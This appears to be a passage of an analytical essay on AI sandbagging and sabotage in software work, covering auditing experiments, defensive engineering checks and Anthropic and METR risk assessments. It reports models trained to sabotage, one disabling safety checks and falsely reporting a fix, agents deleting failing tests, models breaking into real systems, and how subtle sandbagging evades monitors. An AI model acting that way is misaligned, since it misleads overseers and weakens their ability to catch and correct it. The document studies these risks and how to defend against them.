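Developers can also test a model before anyone relies on it, instead of judging its changes one at a time. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. An automated auditing agent then tested the models in a wide range of staged situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does a similar job before real releases, had two hours to work out from the results which models were saboteurs.

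Bowman classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident that the saboteurs were trying to harm the company. Bowman put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each of the two benign models, but above zero because both behaved worse than Anthropic's released models.

The saboteurs did not hide, however, because the researchers had not trained them to. When one had to repair a crashing system that checked AI outputs for danger, it disabled the checks and reported the system fixed. Another wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The audit therefore shows that Anthropic could probably catch a model that sabotaged its work openly, but not whether it could catch one that hid its sabotage.

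Even with such blatant evidence, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It almost always noted the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its overall reports and average scores obscured this evidence for the other two models. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The benign models' erratic behaviour made the task harder than usual, and Treutlein and colleagues think the auditor would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

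The researchers also had an AI judge grade the models' work on ordinary tasks. The judge never flagged the benign models when it looked for clear signs of sabotage, such as destruction that no mistake could explain, but it flagged them too when it looked for any subtle flaw that might indicate sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model that only underperformed subtly would be "much harder to detect", and that auditors might have to compare its average performance across many tasks. The researchers had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

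## Which engineering practices help, whatever the AI's motives?

A team can limit the harm from poor code without knowing why an agent wrote it. A check that rejects slow functions works equally well whether the agent was malicious, hasty or ignorant. Most of the useful practices are older than coding agents. Some automate a judgement about code, and others make it easier for a person to judge the code.

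### Performance budgets

A performance budget limits the time or memory a program may use for a stated amount of work. For a function that removes duplicates from a list, a team might allow five seconds for a million entries, which would block a version that compares every pair. An engineer turns the limit into a test and always runs it on the same machine so that the timings are comparable.

One performance test is easy to run, but a large product needs very many, and timings vary from run to run. Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski (2026), who studied the Firefox browser in *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection*, call it prohibitively expensive to run every performance test on every change. Testing changes in batches takes fewer runs. If 16 changes are tested together and nothing slows down, one run is enough for all of them. If something slows down, engineers can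 find a single culprit in four more runs by repeatedly halving the batch.

Sayedsalehi and colleagues also trained models to predict which changes were likely to cause a slowdown, so that engineers could test those first. When only one of two changes had caused a slowdown, the best model rated that one as riskier about 69% of the time. That is better than guessing, but not accurate enough to justify skipping tests.

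A performance budget covers only the operations and data sizes it lists. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found that even pull requests meant to improve performance seldom included measurements, whether agents or people wrote them. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that when people did offer evidence, they ran benchmarks more often than agents, which tended to argue from the code that it should be faster. Teams could refuse any claim about speed that comes without a measurement.

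### Dependency rules

Some design decisions limit which parts of a system may use which others. An online shop might forbid the code that draws its web pages from reading the payment database directly, so that engineers can later replace the database without changing that code. To enforce this, an engineer assigns each file to a part of the system and lists the forbidden connections. A tool then reads the lines in each file that name the other code the file uses, and rejects any change that adds a forbidden connection. ArchUnit is one such tool, and *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) describes how teams run it automatically on every change.

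A written rule is much weaker if nothing enforces it. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 3,346 open-source projects. They turned 184 dependency rules from these files into automated checks and found that the code already broke 33 of the rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them. Nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. An agent in such a project reads instructions that the code contradicts. The team can record the existing breaches and reject only new ones.

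New breaches were rare, occurring in 0.29% of the changes that showed signs of an agent's help and 0.16% of the others. There were only 14 breaches in total, so the difference could easily be chance.

These checks also miss some dependencies. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten checking tools reported, on average, only 77% of the dependencies in the test code. Humans write the rules, and *ArchGuard-APR* (2026) warns that a mistaken rule can reject good code.

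A program can obey every rule and still have a clumsy design. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had six models build a task manager whose services could communicate only by posting events to a shared channel. When someone commented on a task, the program had to notify the person assigned to it, but the comment service couldn't query the task service for that person's name. The best solutions passed the name along when the user posted the comment. Others used makeshift workarounds or silently broke the rule. Canedo's automated rule checks correlated at only 0.21 with an AI judge's scores for how well the programs followed the rules, so neither could replace the other.

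### Property-based testing

A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every input by running the code on many generated inputs, rather than checking for one expected output. For the function that removes duplicates, the rule might be that the result contains no repeats and includes every value from the original list. The test then checks the results for hundreds of generated lists, some empty, some long and some full of repeats. When a list fails, the tool usually shortens it to the smallest one that still fails, which makes the bug easier to find.

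Nobody has to work out the right answer for each list, which makes the oracle problem easier. The method also works well for missing values and other odd inputs, which ordinary tests often leave out. But the engineer has to choose the properties carefully. If the engineer had stated only that the result contains no repeats, a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

Agents can now write the properties and generators themselves. *Ephyra* (2026) used agents this way to find 167 confirmed bugs in six open-source systems, including 63 in SQLite and 16 in PostgreSQL, two widely used databases. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tried two AI tools on ten programs and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed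 23. The method finds real bugs, but someone has to read all the reports.

### Mutation testing

Tests can run code without checking much about what it does. Mutation testing measures how much they check by making small changes to copies of the program and seeing whether any test fails. For example, a tool might delete the rule about century years from a leap-year function. Tests that try only 2023 and 2024 would still pass, but a test that tries 1900 would fail.

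Some changes alter nothing about how the program behaves, so no test could catch them. The definition in *AgentAssay* (2026), like the usual one, leaves them out:

mutation score = changes caught / (changes made − changes that alter nothing)

Suppose a tool makes 200 changes to a program, 10 of which don't affect its behaviour, and the tests catch 152. The score is 152 / (200 − 10), or 80%. The 38 missed changes are often more useful than the score, because each one shows a specific gap in the tests. Finding the 10 that don't affect behaviour takes some judgement, since no procedure can always tell whether two programs behave identically.

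The tests have to run again for every change, so 200 changes would take ten hours of computer time with a three-minute test suite. Google has two billion lines of code and found the traditional approach unworkable, according to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021). It alters only the lines that a developer has just edited, and during code review it shows the changes that the tests missed. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) found that developers who saw these missed changes wrote more and better tests, and that tests written to catch artificial faults could also catch real ones.

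*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and had them write tests without seeing the code. The researchers then ran those tests on altered versions of each application, each breaking one requirement. Separately, agents wrote the applications from the same specifications.

| Model | Altered versions its tests caught | Reference tests its own programs passed |
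|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 65.4% |

In one case, the specification required a command to accept several files, and an altered version ignored the second file. Sol's test supplied only one file, so the altered version passed.

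The faults were deliberately narrow, and the reference tests catch all of them by construction, so these figures don't show how well human testers would do. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) concludes that Claude's tests are no weaker than people's. Both results could be right if agents write sound tests but too few. Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contained.

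Mutation testing also relies on the current program being correct. If an agent leaves out the century rule and writes a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year, the tests can catch every later change, but they will also fail if someone fixes the bug. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined more than 100,000 AI-written tests and found the mutation score informative for comparing models when the original code was sound, but inapplicable when the goal was to find bugs already in the code. The expected answers therefore need to come from the specification, preferably worked out by someone other than the agent that wrote the program.

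### Formal verification

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover all of a program's inputs, whereas tests cover only a sample. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026) explains that trust in the proof depends on the checker. The proof's author doesn't have to be honest, which makes the method unusually attractive for code from an agent that people don't trust.

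A proof about code covers only what the specification states. For example, a proof that a duplicate remover's output never contains repeats would also be valid for a function that always returns an empty list. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives a more realistic example involving encryption software, which should take the same time whatever the secret key is because attackers can learn about the key from timing differences. An AI could rewrite such software so that it passes every test but contains a step whose timing depends on the key. A proof would rule that out only if the specification covered timing.

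A specification can include speed requirements but can't easily include good design, so a proof that code meets it would be equally valid for the copied and general addition functions.

A proof may also not cover the program that people run. Amazon's cloud division formally verified Cedar, a language for deciding who may access what. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the division tests the production program against a verified specification. Such testing is strong evidence that the program meets the specification, but it is not proof, and *Ephyra* lists two confirmed bugs in Cedar.

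Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) lists an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols among the large verified systems, and describes formal verification as uncommon in industry. Experts had to write proofs by hand, and *RAIN* (2026) notes that in large projects the proofs are often as long as the code or much longer.

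AI agents removed much of that cost in 2026. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in a program verification benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The checker accepted all the proofs, which relied only on the three standard axioms of the proof language, Lean. Verification of practical software has also sped up. A presentation from Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's main cryptographic library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

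The harder part now is deciding what to prove. VeriContest supplied its specifications, and the team that solved it doesn't yet know how well the results carry over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch. Few people can do that productively. An agent could draft the specification too, but a person would then have to check that it requires the right thing. That should be easier than checking the program if the specification is much shorter. Large projects are also still difficult. *Vero* (2026), which has agents write and prove programs with many parts, attributes this to problems with organisation across the whole project rather than a lack of skill at individual proofs.

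### Do independent versions fail independently?

Another way to catch mistakes is to have several programmers write the same program separately, run all the versions and accept the majority answer. This works well if the programmers make different mistakes. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, they will both fail on only one input in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the answers against a trusted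 version. Twenty-three programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

If the programs fail independently, the expected number of inputs on which at least two fail is:

n × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

Here n is the number of inputs, P₀ is the chance that no program fails on a given input, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. Both chances follow from the programs' individual failure rates. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the formula gives about 127 inputs for the 1986 programs. The actual number was 1,255.

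In one million tests, one program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would share about 2 (2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000), but they shared 325. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the same case.

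*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment in three programming languages with AI agents from several companies.

| Programs | Number | Shared failures expected | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, 2026 | 48 | 115 | 429 |

Using different agent systems didn't prevent shared mistakes. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs had calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

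Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of that 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Two correct programs can outvote a bad one, but the vote fails when two of the three make the same mistake.

Both experiments used the same small problem. Knight and Leveson's showed that people can't calculate the method's reliability by assuming independent failures, but they stressed that it didn't show the method to be useless.

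When one AI reviews another's code, the review helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 30% of flaws will together miss 9% if their mistakes are independent and 30% if they are identical. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and reviewer from the same model family will be closer to the second case, particularly if the reviewer has no outside specification to compare the code with.

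Using several different models can still be worthwhile, because only one of them has to notice a flaw. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), sixteen combinations of model and instructions together found 99.5% of the planted bugs, 12.7 percentage points more than the best single combination. A team can measure how much its reviewers' blind spots overlap by giving them code with known flaws and counting the flaws they all miss. This would not reveal a shared hidden aim, since misaligned reviewers might report everything they find in such a test.

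### When nobody owns the whole

Adding agents can also make checking worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose.

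With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most about 5 for two other models. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't use results from one task, or from tests of a single agent, to infer how a team will behave.

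Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did. When they saw harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the recommender task.

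Having the agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This brought the teams close to the single agent's results in nearly every case.

The study used only Claude models and measured how they traded off catching more sepsis cases against spending more money, not how well they designed software. Still, eight coders who each have only one part of a program can just as easily overlook the speed and structure of the whole. Naming an owner for these qualities takes little effort, but if that owner is a misaligned agent, it will have more power to do harm.

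### What people should keep

That is a good reason to make the owner a person, at least for important systems. Before any agent starts work, the owner can write a short design that covers the program's main parts, what each part does, how much data the program must handle and which changes are likely later. Agents then write the code within that design, and the owner must approve any changes to the design, dependency rules or performance budgets.

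This takes time from experienced engineers, who also have to stay familiar with code they no longer write. An owner who approves whatever an agent proposes has little control over the code. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* lists the loss of human control and of design knowledge among the open problems.

Few teams can give all their code this much attention. Knight and Leveson likewise thought few projects could write every program three times, and expected projects to separate out and protect the most critical functions. A team could put payments or access control in a small component that people write or read line by line, and use dependency rules to keep other code from using its internals.

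Simpler code makes this reading feasible. Ghimire and Damian cite research in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and entangled code, even with detailed instructions. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Teams can make review easier by limiting the size of each change, deleting unused code, and having agents submit reorganisation separately from new features. Reviewers can then confirm that the reorganisation doesn't change the program's behaviour before they review the new features.

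Ten small changes can each look sensible yet add up to a poor design, so someone still has to look at the whole program now and then.

### Trying the next change

The most direct way to learn whether code is easy to change is to change it. CodeThread, the experiment in which agents built on code written by humans and by agents, suggests how a team could do this routinely. The team chooses a few realistic follow-up tasks and writes tests for them. A fresh agent then attempts each task on two versions of the code, and the team compares how often it succeeds and how much code it has to change. For the addition functions, the task might be to support a fifth type of number.

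In CodeThread, Patel and colleagues found that agent-written code had an average disadvantage of about 8 percentage points on reorganisation tasks and 4 on bug fixes, so the choice of task matters. Luck also affects individual attempts, so each comparison needs several runs. This is too much work for every pull request but reasonable for an important component every few months, though it still tests only the changes that somebody foresaw.

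### Can an agent game the new checks?

Any measure can be gamed when people or agents have a reason to score well on it. An agent could meet a complexity limit by splitting a function into pieces that make sense only together. It could raise a mutation score with tests that fix every detail of how the program currently works, which would make later changes harder. People do this too. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which architects often responded to a broken design rule by changing the rule instead of the code. More checks could even leave a team worse off if they lead the team to stop examining the code itself.

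This is a serious problem for measures that only stand in for quality, but some measures are hard to satisfy without doing the real work. A function that handles a million varied entries in five seconds is fast enough for those entries, whatever the agent wanted. Likewise, a valid proof shows that the code meets its specification. Both checks can still fail if the requirement is poorly chosen, but a person can control that choice.

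Teams can make their checks harder to game by generating new test inputs each time and by choosing follow-up tasks only after the agent has finished. They can also prevent the agent that writes the code from editing the budgets, rules and expected answers used to judge the code. This helps even when the agent isn't a saboteur, because agents in real coding sessions have deleted failing tests.

It also helps to keep some quality measures out of both training and the agent's instructions, and use them only for monitoring. If the official scores keep rising while follow-up tasks get harder, the official checks no longer measure what the team cares about. The team can act on that without deciding whether the agent meant harm.

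## How large do developers and outside assessors judge the risk to be?

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from its models' misaligned actions as low. METR has reviewed the company's arguments several times and broadly agreed with the ratings, though not with all of the reasoning. Anthropic doesn't think it could reliably catch diffuse sandbagging, so its argument about that risk depends mostly on the belief that the models have no lasting reason to sandbag.

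The ratings have crept upwards since Bowman and colleagues gave the first one in October 2025.

| Report | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

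In April, Anthropic added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low. The risk labels don't seem to have a strict definition, as Mowshowitz points out, so nobody can convert the change from "very low" to "low" into a probability.

### Why the February report relied on motive

In February, Anthropic graded its safeguards against each pathway by how much they added to its confidence. The grades for the three pathways that involve code and research were:

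| Pathway | Model's apparent lack of motive | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code backdoors | Moderate | Moderate |

Lack of motive gets a higher grade for diffuse sandbagging than for the other two pathways because only diffuse sandbagging requires a persistent aim, which testers should have seen if it existed.

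Monitoring is rated lower because this kind of sabotage gives a monitor little to detect. At the time, another Claude model checked at least a tenth of most employees' prompts to the company's coding agent, and a person had to review every change before it was merged into a shared codebase. Anthropic was reasonably confident that its safeguards would catch a model that attempted many actions "strongly suggestive of sabotage". A needlessly slow function doesn't strongly suggest sabotage, so Anthropic had to hope that a model that regularly sandbagged would reveal this in its written reasoning. However, a model may not need written reasoning to do something so simple.

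Anthropic has since strengthened some of these safeguards and weakened others. By August, according to Mowshowitz, the monitors covered much more of the coding work, and staff read about 50 flagged episodes a week. A second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. Anthropic has also dropped mandatory human review for most of its code. Its customers had less protection to begin with. In February, they had ordinary ways to report a problem but no monitoring aimed at sabotage.

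Anthropic also counted its limited dependence on AI as a weak safeguard. On that basis, it estimated that selective sandbagging would be unlikely to make an experiment take more than four times as long. The estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it covers only delay, not false results.

The company admitted that it also could not rely on comparing a model's performance across research areas. If a model completed 80% of its ordinary engineering tasks and 60% of its safety tasks, the gap might exist only because the safety tasks were harder.

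Anthropic's evidence about the model's motives comes largely from auditing it before release. The company has tested its audits on models that its researchers deliberately gave bad traits. In one test, an automated auditor working without human help identified the concerning behaviour in 7 of 10 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed passively sandbagged research, which people could mistake for ordinary weakness.

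This is a single failure by an older auditor, and Anthropic has improved its methods since. But the failure came in the exercise that most resembles diffuse sandbagging, and the company had not fully repeated these tests with its newest tools. Only one of its major exercises used a bad trait that researchers had worked hard to make difficult to find. The audits give good reason to think that Opus 4.6 had no blatant hostile aim but weaker reason to think that it never held back, so a grade of "strong" for lack of motive looks somewhat generous.

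### From "very low" to "low"

The August report describes the company's models as of July 15, 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it attributed the higher rating to its "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had not caught a model sandbagging, but the incidents made it less sure of how its models behave in general, which affects the case against every pathway.

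According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still justified "very low" but chose "low" out of caution. He finds "very low" hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, where Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The total risk includes that risk, so it can't be smaller. He is inclined to say "medium", although he agrees that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely.

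Anthropic's August argument has eight numbered claims. Most address types of misalignment, distinguished by whether the company already knows about them and whether they appear across many situations or only in particular contexts. The first claim, which supports much of the rest, is "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities." A covert capability is an ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to assess and correct a model. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the evidence, current models do badly in tests at reasoning without writing down their steps, keeping incriminating thoughts out of what they write, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave.

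Even if that is right, it is less reassuring about diffuse sandbagging than about the other pathways, because a model needs great skill to plant a useful backdoor but very little to do a mediocre job. In February, Anthropic noted that its argument from the model's limited capabilities did not directly address "diffuse, simple misaligned actions".

### The separate argument about sandbagging

The August report treats diffuse sandbagging separately from other reversible harms, and its argument about those other harms (Claim 5.1) shows why. The report argues that a model that wanted to do harm would probably try many times, some attempts would happen under monitoring, the company would notice at least one, and it would then act to prevent the rest.

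Repetition makes this persuasive. If a monitor has a chance q of recognising each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of recognising at least one of k attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q, the chance of catching any one attempt, is 5%, a model that makes 50 attempts gets caught at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The real figure would be lower if the monitor kept missing attempts for the same reason, but more attempts would still raise the chance of getting caught.

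The third step fails for sandbagging. Reviewers might notice all 50 of a model's slow functions, and even fix them, without recognising any as an attempt at harm. Then q is close to zero however carefully they read, and more attempts make detection more likely only if somebody is counting them.

In Claim 5.2, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging is "likely to be mitigated". It reasons that sandbagging alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that people have some chance of catching it. The first part is plausible, since delaying a safeguard does damage only if something else goes wrong before the safeguard is in place. The second is less convincing, because Anthropic itself acknowledges that sandbagging is hard to detect.

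Claim 5.2 also leaves out misalignment that is both unknown and widespread, the kind that best fits diffuse sandbagging. Claim 6 covers that kind, and there Anthropic says only that harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Mowshowitz rejects even that, because the company's defences would already have failed if misalignment had spread so widely without detection.

For the worst case, Anthropic therefore relies on Claim 3, that severe, widespread and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. The August report has a more elaborate structure than the February one, but the main protection against diffuse sandbagging is still that the models probably aren't inclined to do it.

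### If the models can hide more than Anthropic thinks

Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. It also concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. Readers can work out the effect on each claim from what that claim depends on.

| Anthropic's conclusion | If models do have strong covert capabilities |
|---|---|
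| Known misalignment does little harm (Claim 2) | Weaker, because the known misbehaviour might be only the part that shows |
| Severe, widespread, unknown misalignment is very unlikely (Claim 3) | Loses most of its support, because tests of a hostile model could look clean |
| Unknown misalignment in particular contexts does little harm (Claim 4) | Loses most of its support, and had less to begin with |
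| The company would catch and stop most other harm (Claims 5.1 and 5.3) | Falls, because it may never notice an attempt |
| Harm from diffuse sandbagging is likely to be mitigated (Claim 5.2) | Much weaker, because only the quality of the work could reveal it |
| The eight pathways cover the important risks (Claim 7) | Mostly unaffected |

Claim 3 would keep some support from Anthropic's difficulty in creating capable schemers on purpose, although it ran those experiments on weaker models.

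Much of the August argument has the same form: if something were badly wrong, we would have seen signs of it, and we haven't. Critics call this an argument from absence of evidence, which can be perfectly sound. How much it proves depends on how likely the signs were to appear. Suppose that before testing, the chance that a model has a hostile aim is p, that the tests would expose such an aim with probability d, and that they never wrongly accuse a good model. If the tests find nothing, the remaining chance of a hostile aim is:

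p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 5%. If the tests would expose a hostile aim 90% of the time, passing them reduces the chance of one to about 0.5%. If they would expose it half the time, passing them reduces the chance to 2.6%. If the model can always recognise a test and behave well in it, d is zero and the chance stays at 5%, however many tests it passes. Claim 1 is in effect a claim that d is high.

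The cybersecurity incidents are a real example of signs going unnoticed. Mowshowitz asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice misbehaviour, when it had run tests with accidental internet access and found out only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some relevant ones. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found another break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic and METR had therefore both judged that model's risk to be very low without knowing about the break-in.

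Anthropic can reasonably reply that it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude examined the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the earlier absence of reports. But the first scan looked for traces such as web addresses, and deliberately mediocre code leaves no comparable trace, so a clean result from this kind of search would be weak evidence against sandbagging.

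### How far METR agreed

METR has examined these arguments since the beginning. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a report on Opus 4.6 that is nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February Risk Report. METR again had the full text and other materials. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about how well the alignment assessment could detect misbehaviour. METR thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more like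 it.

METR also wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence that the model does not cause dramatic harm, but it is almost irrelevant to diffuse sandbagging, which would make safety research go a little worse than it should without causing an incident.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses the August argument. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the company had overlooked something in its own records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none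 of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

METR had much greater access for its next review, which concerned a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research too much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical of the February version of this section, concluding that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low".

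Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold delay from sandbagging assumed that people still did much of the work. If AI has now roughly doubled the pace of progress, a model that held back selectively could slow safety research more than it could in February.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for other researchers to be able to examine that evidence, and they can't.

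### OpenAI, Google and Meta

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI's own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected the risk to get substantially worse within months.

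METR's finding that a motive was plausible is compatible with Anthropic's February report, which relied heavily on the lack of one. An agent could start a small rogue deployment after misbehaving once, whereas diffuse sandbagging requires the same inclination in thousands of sessions. METR was also describing four companies together.

The conclusion of METR's report about rogue deployments doesn't necessarily extend to poor code. The report marks "indirect undermining of human control" as out of scope, according to an online summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). Slowly weakening safety research seems to belong in that category, since an agent could do it during its assigned work without ever running unsupervised. Limiting the pilot to rogue deployments was sensible because they are definite events that assessors can look for, but it means the report doesn't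 estimate the risk of sandbagging at OpenAI, Google or Meta.

METR is unusually frank about how the arrangement limited it. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier agreements.

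### What the threat model leaves out

Mowshowitz objects that the August report's misalignment scenario focuses on intentional harm and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. In February, Anthropic had included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the possible causes of catastrophe, but the pathways it described for damaging code and research all involved deliberate acts.

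Carelessness can do as much damage as malice. Mowshowitz cites the recent failures at OpenAI, which he thinks involved mostly incidental harm, including damage to the company's training process. He also repeats the researcher Nate Soares's point that an AI that isn't misaligned could still produce a misaligned model by training it carelessly.

Anthropic could reply that carelessness is a different problem with different remedies. A careless model makes errors whether or not anyone is checking, so spot checks give a fair estimate of its error rate, and repeating an important experiment will usually expose the errors. Counting every bug as misalignment would also make the term useless for finding hostile models. This defends the definition well, but it is a less convincing reason to leave careless work out of the overall rating. A reader who wants to know how likely AI is to ruin safety research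 needs both risks added together.

Mowshowitz also worries about underperformance from lack of motivation, which is harder to classify. It isn't quite a mistake, since the model could have done better, but it involves no plan, so there may be no incriminating reasoning for a monitor to find. The August report defines misalignment broadly enough that this might count. Under its definition, a model's internal process is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. Quietly trying less hard at safety research than at other work could meet that definition even if the model had no hidden goal.

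Anthropic could reply that its models have made similar progress on safety-related and general tests, and that a serious lack of effort should have prevented this. But that progress is only weak evidence of how hard a model tries outside tests.
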